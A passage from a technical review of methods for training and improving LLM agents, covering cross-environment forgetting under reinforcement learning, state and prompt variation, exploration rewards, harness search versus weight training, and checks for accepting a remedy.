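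Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld. At first the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, which left GRPO too little to learn from, so they prepared two starting versions:

- the version without warm-up had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop;
- the version with warm-up had supervised fine-tuning on expert runs from SciWorld and on the model's own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop.

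They then trained each version in one environment for 150 steps, three times over, and tested it in the others. Success rates fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose by 1.5 points or less in the other two, both in Sokoban. The table shows the results for the version with warm-up, in percentage points.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per run | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other three |
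|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training an agent in one environment harms its performance in others less if the training environment's states contain a lot of information and its tasks need long plans. They argue that realism matters less. The agent's success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, but to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, which looks much more like SciWorld.

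The results in the table could also mean that an agent forgets more when it learns more, since ALFWorld training brought both the largest gain and the largest loss. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, until its gain reached 68.4 points. Its average loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7, so the size of the gain doesn't fully explain the loss. But its success rate in SciWorld had dropped to 9.7%, so it no longer had an advantage over the ALFWorld agent there. The link with rich states and long plans is promising but tentative, because it rests on only four environments, which differ in many other ways.

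### Adding irrelevant text to the state

A developer can't easily change the length of a plan without changing the task, but can easily make the states richer. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the observations in about half of the training runs. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a page from an online shop. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

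The table gives average success rates in the environments where the agent did not train, in percent.

| Trained in | Warm-up | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | No | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| WebShop | No | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Sokoban | No | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | Yes | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
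| Sokoban | Yes | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The extra text reduced the loss in all six cases, by 1 to 5 points, and only slightly lowered performance in the training environment. But every agent still did worse in the other environments than before training.

These averages come from the paper's individual success rates because its summary figures are unreliable. For the agents without warm-up, the summary lists relative improvements of 33%, 36% and 43%, but the success rates imply 20%, 22% and 30%. The text gives a third figure for ALFWorld, 7%. The general conclusion holds with either set of numbers, and the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version repeats it.

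Too little text may have no effect, and too much makes the task hard to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the amount until the score in the training environment starts to drop.

### Keep the reasoning, even if it seems useless

An agent can also learn to act without writing reasoning first, which is faster and sometimes works better in the training environment. Without warm-up, the agent trained in ALFWorld solved 77.0% of tasks there without reasoning and 73.0% with it. With warm-up, the agent gained 60.7 points from Sokoban training without reasoning and 35.7 with it.

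Without reasoning, the agent did worse in environments other than the one it was trained in. After warm-up and ALFWorld training, it solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. After Sokoban training, its average success rate in the other three environments was 22.3% with reasoning and 14.3% without. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in the training environment.

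In all but one of the seven comparisons, the agent did worse in other environments without reasoning. The exception was the WebShop agent trained without warm-up, which did slightly better. The experiment switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the loss may come from having no reasoning during the test. The paper describes some of the losses as falls of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, but the individual results leave little doubt that performance generally fell.

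### What an imitation warm-up protects

Comparing the two starting versions shows how a warm-up affects later forgetting. Each cell gives the success rate (%) before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained in | Tested in | In the warm-up data | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
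| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The warm-up helped the agent keep more of its ability in the environments it covered, but caused the agent to lose ability in Sokoban, which it did not cover. The table leaves out the ALFWorld agent's results in WebShop because Liu and colleagues give two different sets of figures, though both show a smaller loss with the warm-up.

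For ALFWorld and WebShop, no expert had to produce the warm-up data that gave this protection, because the data were the model's own runs, including failures. The evidence for harm is weaker because it comes from a single environment with low scores, but it is still a reason to use broad warm-up data when the agent's future environment is unknown.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the starting models explain part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues began with ordinary Qwen models, which had yet to learn general habits such as how to search. The Llama model in the other study had gained nearly all of its WebShop ability from recent training, and it lost more than half of that ability when it was trained in a different environment without warm-up. Recently learned skills may be the easiest to lose. But the Llama model's ALFWorld score also fell, even though that version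 had no special training in ALFWorld.

The test environments also differ. BabyAI, which supplied most of the 7B model's average gain, was not in the study by Liu and colleagues. But both studies tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop. In those tests, scores rose in three of four cases for the Qwen models and fell in all four for Llama, so the choice of environments can't be the only reason the results differ.

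Scoring may also matter. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit in WebShop, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. An agent that learns to find a closer but still imperfect product improves its score only under partial credit. The studies also differ in model family, length of training and step limits, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

The two studies disagree less than it seems, because in both, the gain in the training environment was many times larger than any average gain in other environments. A developer who trains an agent in one environment should expect little or no benefit in a new one, and should check whether the training has made the agent perform worse there.

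### Agents tied to the wording of their prompt

An agent may depend on how the prompt is worded, even in the environment where it trained. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) calls this prompt overfitting. It tested three small models, with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters, in BabyAI and in a text game about tidying a house. Reinforcement learning made the models more sensitive to changes in the prompt's format.

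The proposed remedy adds a second training goal of keeping the model's internal representation of a state similar across prompt formats. Models trained this way relied more on the description of the state and less on the format. They performed about as well as models trained on several prompt formats at once, and they generalised better.

Larger models still have this problem. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) rewords ALFWorld's instructions, which normally follow a few fixed templates. Every model tested lost 21% to 52% of its success rate. The models included a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken after similar observations in different runs.

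| Model | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained in ALFWorld with GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, not trained in ALFWorld | 82.1% | 60.1% |

Rewording the instructions almost erased the trained agent's lead. Overfitting explains only part of its loss, since the model without ALFWorld training lost 22 points too. The trained agent lost 12 points more than that, and this difference is a better estimate of how much the training depended on the templates, though the two models also differ in size and generation. Rewording also changed the ranking of the training methods, so comparing them on the original instructions may lead to choosing the wrong one.

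These results fit the comparison by Lv and colleagues, in which irrelevant text around the request lowered the reinforcement-trained agent's score by 30 points. Varying the request during training is an obvious thing to try.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B by GRPO on 3,920 examples of tool use, presenting the same tasks through several altered interfaces. Two extra terms reward the model for behaving consistently across these interfaces, which makes it more robust. The tests include typos in the request and decoy tools that resemble the right ones. The renaming test by Gu and colleagues, which blocks the original action names, can also show whether such training has worked.

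### Rewarding the agent for finding something new

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions the agent tries. SPA addresses exploration collapse by first teaching the model how the environment works, and TFAS rewards valid actions. Two other 2026 methods encourage the agent to gather more information during training.

#### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalises every step whose observation exactly repeats an earlier one in the same run. Each penalty is one fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 repeats add up to half that reward. The method gives no bonus for new observations, because an agent could collect one by wandering without doing its task.

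ALFWorld answers every invalid action with the same message, so the agent receives a penalty for each invalid action after the first, even one it has not tried before. This pushes the agent to check whether an action is possible.

To isolate the penalty's effect, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B using PPO for 100 steps, both with and without the penalty. The table shows how the two agents behaved in rooms that were not in the training data.

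| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Runs in which the agent found the object it needed | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Valid action straight after an invalid one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

The first two rows measure behavior close to what is penalized, so some improvement there is unsurprising. Finding the object more often is better evidence that the agent explores usefully.

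After 300 training steps, the agent solved 95.3% of tasks in familiar rooms and 94.5% in new ones. An agent trained with GiGPO solved 89.1% and 82.8%, respectively. Each figure comes from 128 runs of a single trained agent. The new rooms have the same commands and kinds of object as the familiar ones, so they represent the mildest kind of novelty.

The method suits ALFWorld particularly well. In a terminal, exact matching would miss some repetition, because two error messages about the same problem may differ in a file name or a time. Dupty and colleagues recommend measuring similarity in such environments. In WebShop, their agent's success rate was 78.3%, against a published 65.0% for GiGPO, but it repeated itself almost as often as a GiGPO agent they trained themselves, so less repetition probably explains little of the gain.

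#### Tips that the agent later learns to do without

GRPO gives the agent a score for each attempt but no record of what it tried. In SciWorld, an agent told to turn on a red light bulb kept trying to use the bulb in a room that did not contain one. The agent never went to look for the bulb, and more training did not help.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, combine reinforcement learning with written notes. Their method, EMPO², works as follows:

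1. After an attempt, the model writes a short tip, such as that it searched the kitchen and bathroom but found no green wire.
2. In some later attempts, the harness adds up to ten relevant tips to the input. In others, the agent works without them.
3. When an attempt used tips, the weight update sometimes keeps them in the input and sometimes leaves them out. Leaving them out teaches the model to act well without them, much as ReflectPO does with its hints.
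4. The agent earns a small extra reward for reaching states unlike those it has seen before.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on five variants of each SciWorld task and tested it without tips on 20 new variants. Scores range from −100 to 100. The average was −61.3 for the untrained model, 33.2 after GRPO and 75.9 after EMPO². On the task of powering an electrical component, EMPO² scored 94.3 and GRPO 15.1. Both methods did poorly at measuring a melting point (27.6 and 19.8), and GRPO scored slightly higher on one paint-mixing task.

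In WebShop, the success rate was 76.9%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO and 75.2% for the better version of GiGPO. The lead over GiGPO is smaller than the spread between training runs. Exploration probably matters less in WebShop because the agent can find most of what it needs through the search bar.

Liu, Kim and colleagues also moved trained agents to a different SciWorld task and let them collect tips there without further updating their weights. Across three such moves, the EMPO² agent's score improved by an average of 136% within ten rounds. Agents trained with GRPO adapted less reliably and sometimes did worse than the untrained model. The researchers call these findings preliminary. All the tasks were in the same simulated laboratory, and the percentage gain is hard to interpret because scores can be negative.

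### An order for the choices

No study has tested all these choices together. The order below puts first the decisions that are hardest to change later.

1. Choose the environments. Use several if possible, and hold at least one back for testing. Look for environments that practise a skill the agent will need, as SearchQA did for WebShop, and prefer detailed observations and long tasks when the options are otherwise equal. The model must succeed at least occasionally, or it will have nothing to learn from.
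2. Vary what the agent reads. Reword the requests, rename the tools and add irrelevant details to some of the observations. This costs little and leaves the tasks and rewards unchanged.
3. Keep written reasoning switched on. Judge it by the score in the held-out environment, because the training environment may favor an agent that does not reason.
4. Use an imitation warm-up if the model almost never succeeds. Include runs from every environment in which the agent has to keep its ability. The model's own runs may be enough for those it can already handle.
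5. Decide on the sequence. If all the environments are available at the start, mixing their tasks avoids having to find a good order. If a new one arrives later, train on it separately, then retest the agent in all the others, including those in which it never trained. Save a copy of the model before each stage so that you can go back if a score has dropped.

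## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Training the weights is usually the most expensive way to correct an agent, and changing the prompt or harness can often fix the same fault. It makes sense to try the cheapest change that addresses the symptom first, and to decide beforehand what result would show that it hasn't worked.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Try first | Ruled out if | Try next |
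|---|---|---|---|
| Misread format | Clearer text, or a list of valid actions that the harness enforces | Nearly all actions are valid and the agent still fails | Fine-tuning on varied interfaces |
| Unknown rules | Exploration without a task, with notes for later runs | The agent fails even when the prompt states the correct rules | Training on what its actions lead to |
| Too little exploration | A harness that tries each safe option once or lists what is unexplored | The agent has seen the better option's results and still avoids it | Reinforcement learning with a reward for exploring |
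| Repeated failed actions | A loop guard, which interrupts the agent after a few repeats | The loops stop but success does not rise | Reinforcement learning that also rewards valid actions |
| Right reasoning, wrong action | A written conclusion before each action, which the harness compares with the action | The conclusion itself is wrong | Reinforcement learning on the agent's own reasoning and actions |

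No study has tested this whole sequence, so the order in the table is only a starting point. The third column matters because different faults can look the same. If an agent repeats a failed command because it knows no alternative, a loop guard will only make it fail in another way. The developer should instead treat the problem as one of unknown rules.

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a well-matched remedy can achieve. The agents in the study repair security flaws in real software. Claude Opus 5.5 reads their runs and proposes changes to the harness, and a change is kept only if it raises the success rate on separate tasks.

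Gemma-4-31B often got stuck. In one run it found the faulty function within a few steps, then printed the same pieces of code 133 times in a row and never edited a file. Its new harness interrupts it after three repeats, lets it restart with a note to itself, and makes it write a hypothesis before every command. The share of runs that ended without the agent submitting or giving up fell from 45% to 0.5%, and success on 200 held-out tasks rose from 45.5% to 77.7%.

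The smaller Gemma-4-E4B had the opposite problem and gave up after a median of 16 steps. Better editing tools helped, as did a tool that rebuilds the program and repeats the crash test, which the agent must pass before finishing. Its success rate rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. A loop guard made no measurable difference.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Access to weights | Feedback | Runs | Safe place to practise |
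|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual edit of the prompt or harness | No | Failed runs to read | Tens | Useful |
| Notes from exploration | No | The environment's replies | About ten long runs per site | Essential |
| Automatic search for a prompt or harness | No | A checker | Several hundred to 7,000 | Essential |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Good example runs | 500 to 6,000 examples | For collecting the runs |
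| Reinforcement learning | Yes | A reward for each run | 1,000 to 24,000 | Essential |

Counting only training runs understates how many runs a harness search needs. Lbath and colleagues report that Gemma-4-31B's harness needed 190 training runs, while reinforcement learning needed 1,408 to reach the same success rate. The 190 exclude the runs used to decide which harness edits to keep. Each round compared up to three harnesses on 40 tasks, so four full rounds would add at least 480 runs. The harness search still needed no training hardware, and the calls to Claude cost about $22.

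Reinforcement learning produced no significant gain for Gemma-4-E4B after 3,584 training runs, because almost all the runs earned zero reward. A model that reads failed runs can still find something to fix.

A short harness search can indicate whether training is worthwhile. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the harness and the weights of small Qwen3.5 models separately. On questions that required a search engine, changing the harness matched the best result of weight training with 5.8% as many runs. On competition mathematics, the model with the changed harness kept running out of space before it answered, so it reached only 0.4%, compared with 15.4% for weight training.

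The harness can still matter even if a search fails. After a little weight training, a search of 4,608 runs raised the share of mathematics responses with a readable answer by 3.5 points, whereas ten times as many runs had raised it by 0.6 points without any training.

### Training the prompt and the weights together

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, alternated prompt optimization with fine-tuning on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose worked examples for the prompt, fine-tuned the model on its own successful outputs, then chose examples again. Some combination of the two gave the best score for seven of the nine model-task pairs. On HotpotQA, however, the full sequence scored only 1.7 points higher on average than choosing examples alone.

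*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3-8B. GEPA revises a set of prompts before every six weight updates, and the model then trains with all of them. The combination reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on two tasks and about 71% as many on mathematics. The total saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because each prompt search also uses runs.

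The combination also had a higher estimated ceiling: 47.4% against 43.0% on predicting a program's output, 49.2% against 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% on checking claims. In the claim-checking test, the trained weights and the learned prompt scored 21.2% together but only 11.6% and 10.6% separately, so a developer who trains them jointly should deploy both.

On other kinds of tasks, without the learned prompts, the combined method did about as well as reinforcement learning. Its main advantage there was that the model could still learn a new task afterward. After training on mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone could learn almost nothing about checking claims, while the model trained by the combined method learned nearly as well as one without the mathematics training. These tasks all require a single answer, so the results provide little evidence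 about acting in an environment.

Later studies changed the whole harness, not just the prompt. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repair the harness after failures, then fine-tunes the agent on runs collected with the repaired version. For Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, two rounds raised the average score on competition mathematics with a code tool from 58.5% to 78.9%. A hand-designed harness without training scored 54.2%.

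Most of the improvement therefore came after fine-tuning began, but the study didn't test fine-tuning alone, so the benefit of combining fine-tuning with harness revisions is unknown. One of the three competitions, AIME 2024, may not have been held out either. In the paper's detailed example, which took over 200 hours, the system used AIME 2024 scores to revise the harness 22 times. The example's final score of 63.3% matches the 8-billion-parameter model's starting score on AIME 2024 in the main results.

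Four studies do test each part alone. Besides WHALE, these are *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026), on office documents and business software; *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), on software repair; and *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a second model to write the harness. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Study | Test | Harness only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
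| *WHALE* | Competition mathematics | 0.4 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| *VACE* | OfficeQA | 35.3 | 38.8 | 45.3 |
| *VACE* | AutomationBench | 61.6 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| *CoHARL* | SWE-rebench | 21.2 | 20.3 | 27.6 |
| *JoMoHa* | ALFWorld | 80.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |

Combined training won every time, but the tests differ in quality. CoHARL separates training and test tasks best, training on tasks from before 2026 and testing on 110 from after March 2026. WHALE reports each method's best score on the test questions themselves, which inflates all its results. VACE used separate test tasks, but its 6.4-point lead on OfficeQA amounts to about seven questions and comes from one trained agent. None of these tests shows that combined training helps in an entirely new environment.

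The order and length of the training phases also matter. WHALE scored 48.3% on search questions with short alternating phases, compared with 43.0% when all the weight training came first. In an early version of JoMoHa's training, long alternating phases first raised success in ALFWorld from 83.0% to 90.5%, then lowered it to 31.5%. Each new harness should also pass a test with the current weights. In VACE, 17 of 44 proposed harness changes lowered the score, and results were 4.6 to 7.0 points lower without this test.

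### One case, two budgets

Suppose an agent buys products well in familiar web shops but fails in a new one. Its developer has no access to the weights and can afford 300 runs. A full GEPA search is out of reach, since the shortest in the published comparison took 1,839 runs. One reasonable plan is:

1. Use 60 runs on 30 tasks, two runs each, to find the first mistakes. Work in a test copy of the shop, or have the harness stop before payment.
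2. Use 40 runs to try one or two changes on the same tasks.
3. Use the remaining 200 on 100 new tasks, with one run each for the old and the new agent.

If the agent pasted whole requests into the search bar in the failed runs, as the untrained model did in WebShop, the developer could tell it to search for the key details and could also block repeated searches. If the agent looks for a "Search" button on a page where the button is labeled "Go", the developer should first give it a list of the page's buttons. The harness can load these instructions only in the new shop, so the agent's behavior elsewhere doesn't change.

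With a starting success rate of 35%, the final comparison can reliably detect only a gain of about 19 points, and smaller gains are more likely. On WebShop, Wu, Lan and colleagues report success rates for Qwen3.5-9B of 31.2% with its default harness, 37.4% with a ReAct prompt, and at most 36.6% with harnesses that stronger models edited. Confirming a gain from 31.2% to 37.4% would take about 900 runs per version. After 300 runs, the developer may have to keep a sensible change without knowing whether it helped.

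Now suppose the weights are open and the budget is 24,000 runs, as many as GRPO used in the comparison with GEPA. The developer could divide them like this:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 600 |
| Short harness search | 4,600 |
| Reinforcement learning, alternating with small harness changes | 14,000 |
| Checks on each proposed harness | 1,800 |
| Final test | 3,000 |

The harness search comes first because it may make the training unnecessary. The training allowance is about twice the 7,200 runs scheduled in CoHARL.

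The final test allows three runs of each version on 500 tasks, enough to detect a gain of roughly five points. It would easily confirm a gain as large as the one from joint training, which brought Qwen3.5-9B to 45.8% in WebShop, about 15 points above the default harness.

### The acceptance test

A remedy is ready for use when it passes five checks:

1. The error it targets has become rarer.
2. Success on held-out tasks has risen by more than chance would explain.
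3. The agent can still do what it could do before.
4. Pass@k has not fallen.
5. The gain survives a change of harness or model.

The first check confirms that the remedy worked for the expected reason, but an agent can stop making one error and still fail because of another. Lbath and colleagues also directly edited a few of Gemma-4-E4B's weights, which stopped it from giving up early. However, 78% of its runs then hit the step limit, and success rose by only 7 points.

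For the second check, the developer needs runs that were not used to choose the remedy. Lbath and colleagues repeated each promising comparison with fresh runs before accepting a change. In all, they rejected the proposed changes in 17 of 22 rounds across the two Gemma models.

An average can hide lost abilities, so the third check is to count the tasks that the agent has gained and lost. In the same study, a rival method raised Gemma-4-31B's average score by 19 points, but the agent gained 39 tasks and lost 34. These counts don't match the change in the average, probably because a task counts as solved by the original agent if it succeeded in any attempt. Some of the 34 losses may therefore be bad luck, and repeating those tasks would show which are real. In Co-Harness, a repair has to reduce the targeted failure without lowering the score on other tasks. After any training, the developer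 should also retest the agent in its older environments.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the fourth check is useful. A new harness for GPT-OSS-20B raised pass@1 by 25.1 points on a test of choosing legal charges, but raised pass@64 by only 3.0. The harness mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve sometimes. When the researchers used a harness on three other datasets it had not been built for, pass@64 fell on all three, although pass@1 rose slightly on two.

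Greater reliability may be enough for the developer, unless the agent will train on its own successes or a checker will choose among its attempts. A new harness can also let an agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. On one HotpotQA question, the original harness repeated the whole question as its second search and never reached the page it needed in 128 runs. The new harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly in 122 of 128 runs.

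### When the model changes

The fifth check is the most likely to need repeating because models change often. The 2026 evidence is mixed, as these changes in success rate or score show.

| Harness built for | Used with | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Coding; office work | +0.3; +6.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding; office work | +2.6; +1.1 |
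| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GAIA2 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | Terminal-Bench | +9.8 on average |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | Security repair | +24.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | Security repair | −12.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3.5 | Security repair | −3.0 |

The first two rows come from *Harness^2* (2026), the third from *AutoSaddler* (2026), the fourth from *MemoHarness* (2026) and the rest from Lbath and colleagues. Only the first row covers a later version of the same commercial model, so there is little direct evidence about successors. The Terminal-Bench average is also less reliable than it looks because the evaluation had only 18 tasks.

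*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) also found gains in all five alternative model settings it tried, but in *VERSE*, ten harnesses brought almost no benefit on average when moved to new models. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in a terminal command, tended to carry over, while fixes for one model's habits did not.

A harness trained with one model can help a model from a different family more than it helps a fine-tuned version of the original model. *HarnessNet* (2026) applied an ALFWorld harness trained with Qwen3.5-9B to two other models, both of which failed most tasks without it. With the harness, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 49.5% of tasks and a Gemma model succeeded in 68.8%.

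A fault in the harness that does little harm at first can do serious harm after the model is trained further. Wu, Lan and colleagues tested the same ALFWorld harness with two versions of a model. The harness lowered the earlier version's success rate by 4 points and the later version's by 17. In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a programming error, the harness did not register that the sponge was clean and kept prompting the agent to clean it. The earlier version still finished in 14 turns. The later version finished in 14 turns without the harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it.

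Learned prompts carry a similar risk. In the Haiku test, the agent scored 31.4% with prompts that GEPA had tuned with Opus 4.6 and 30.0% with the default prompts, a difference within the spread between runs. After a model change, a developer should run the new model on the same tasks with and without the old additions. If the additions no longer help, the developer should remove rules written for the old model's habits first and general tools last. A stronger model may do just as well without any of them. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 87.5% of the security tasks with the basic harness, and a harness built specially for it did not raise that score.
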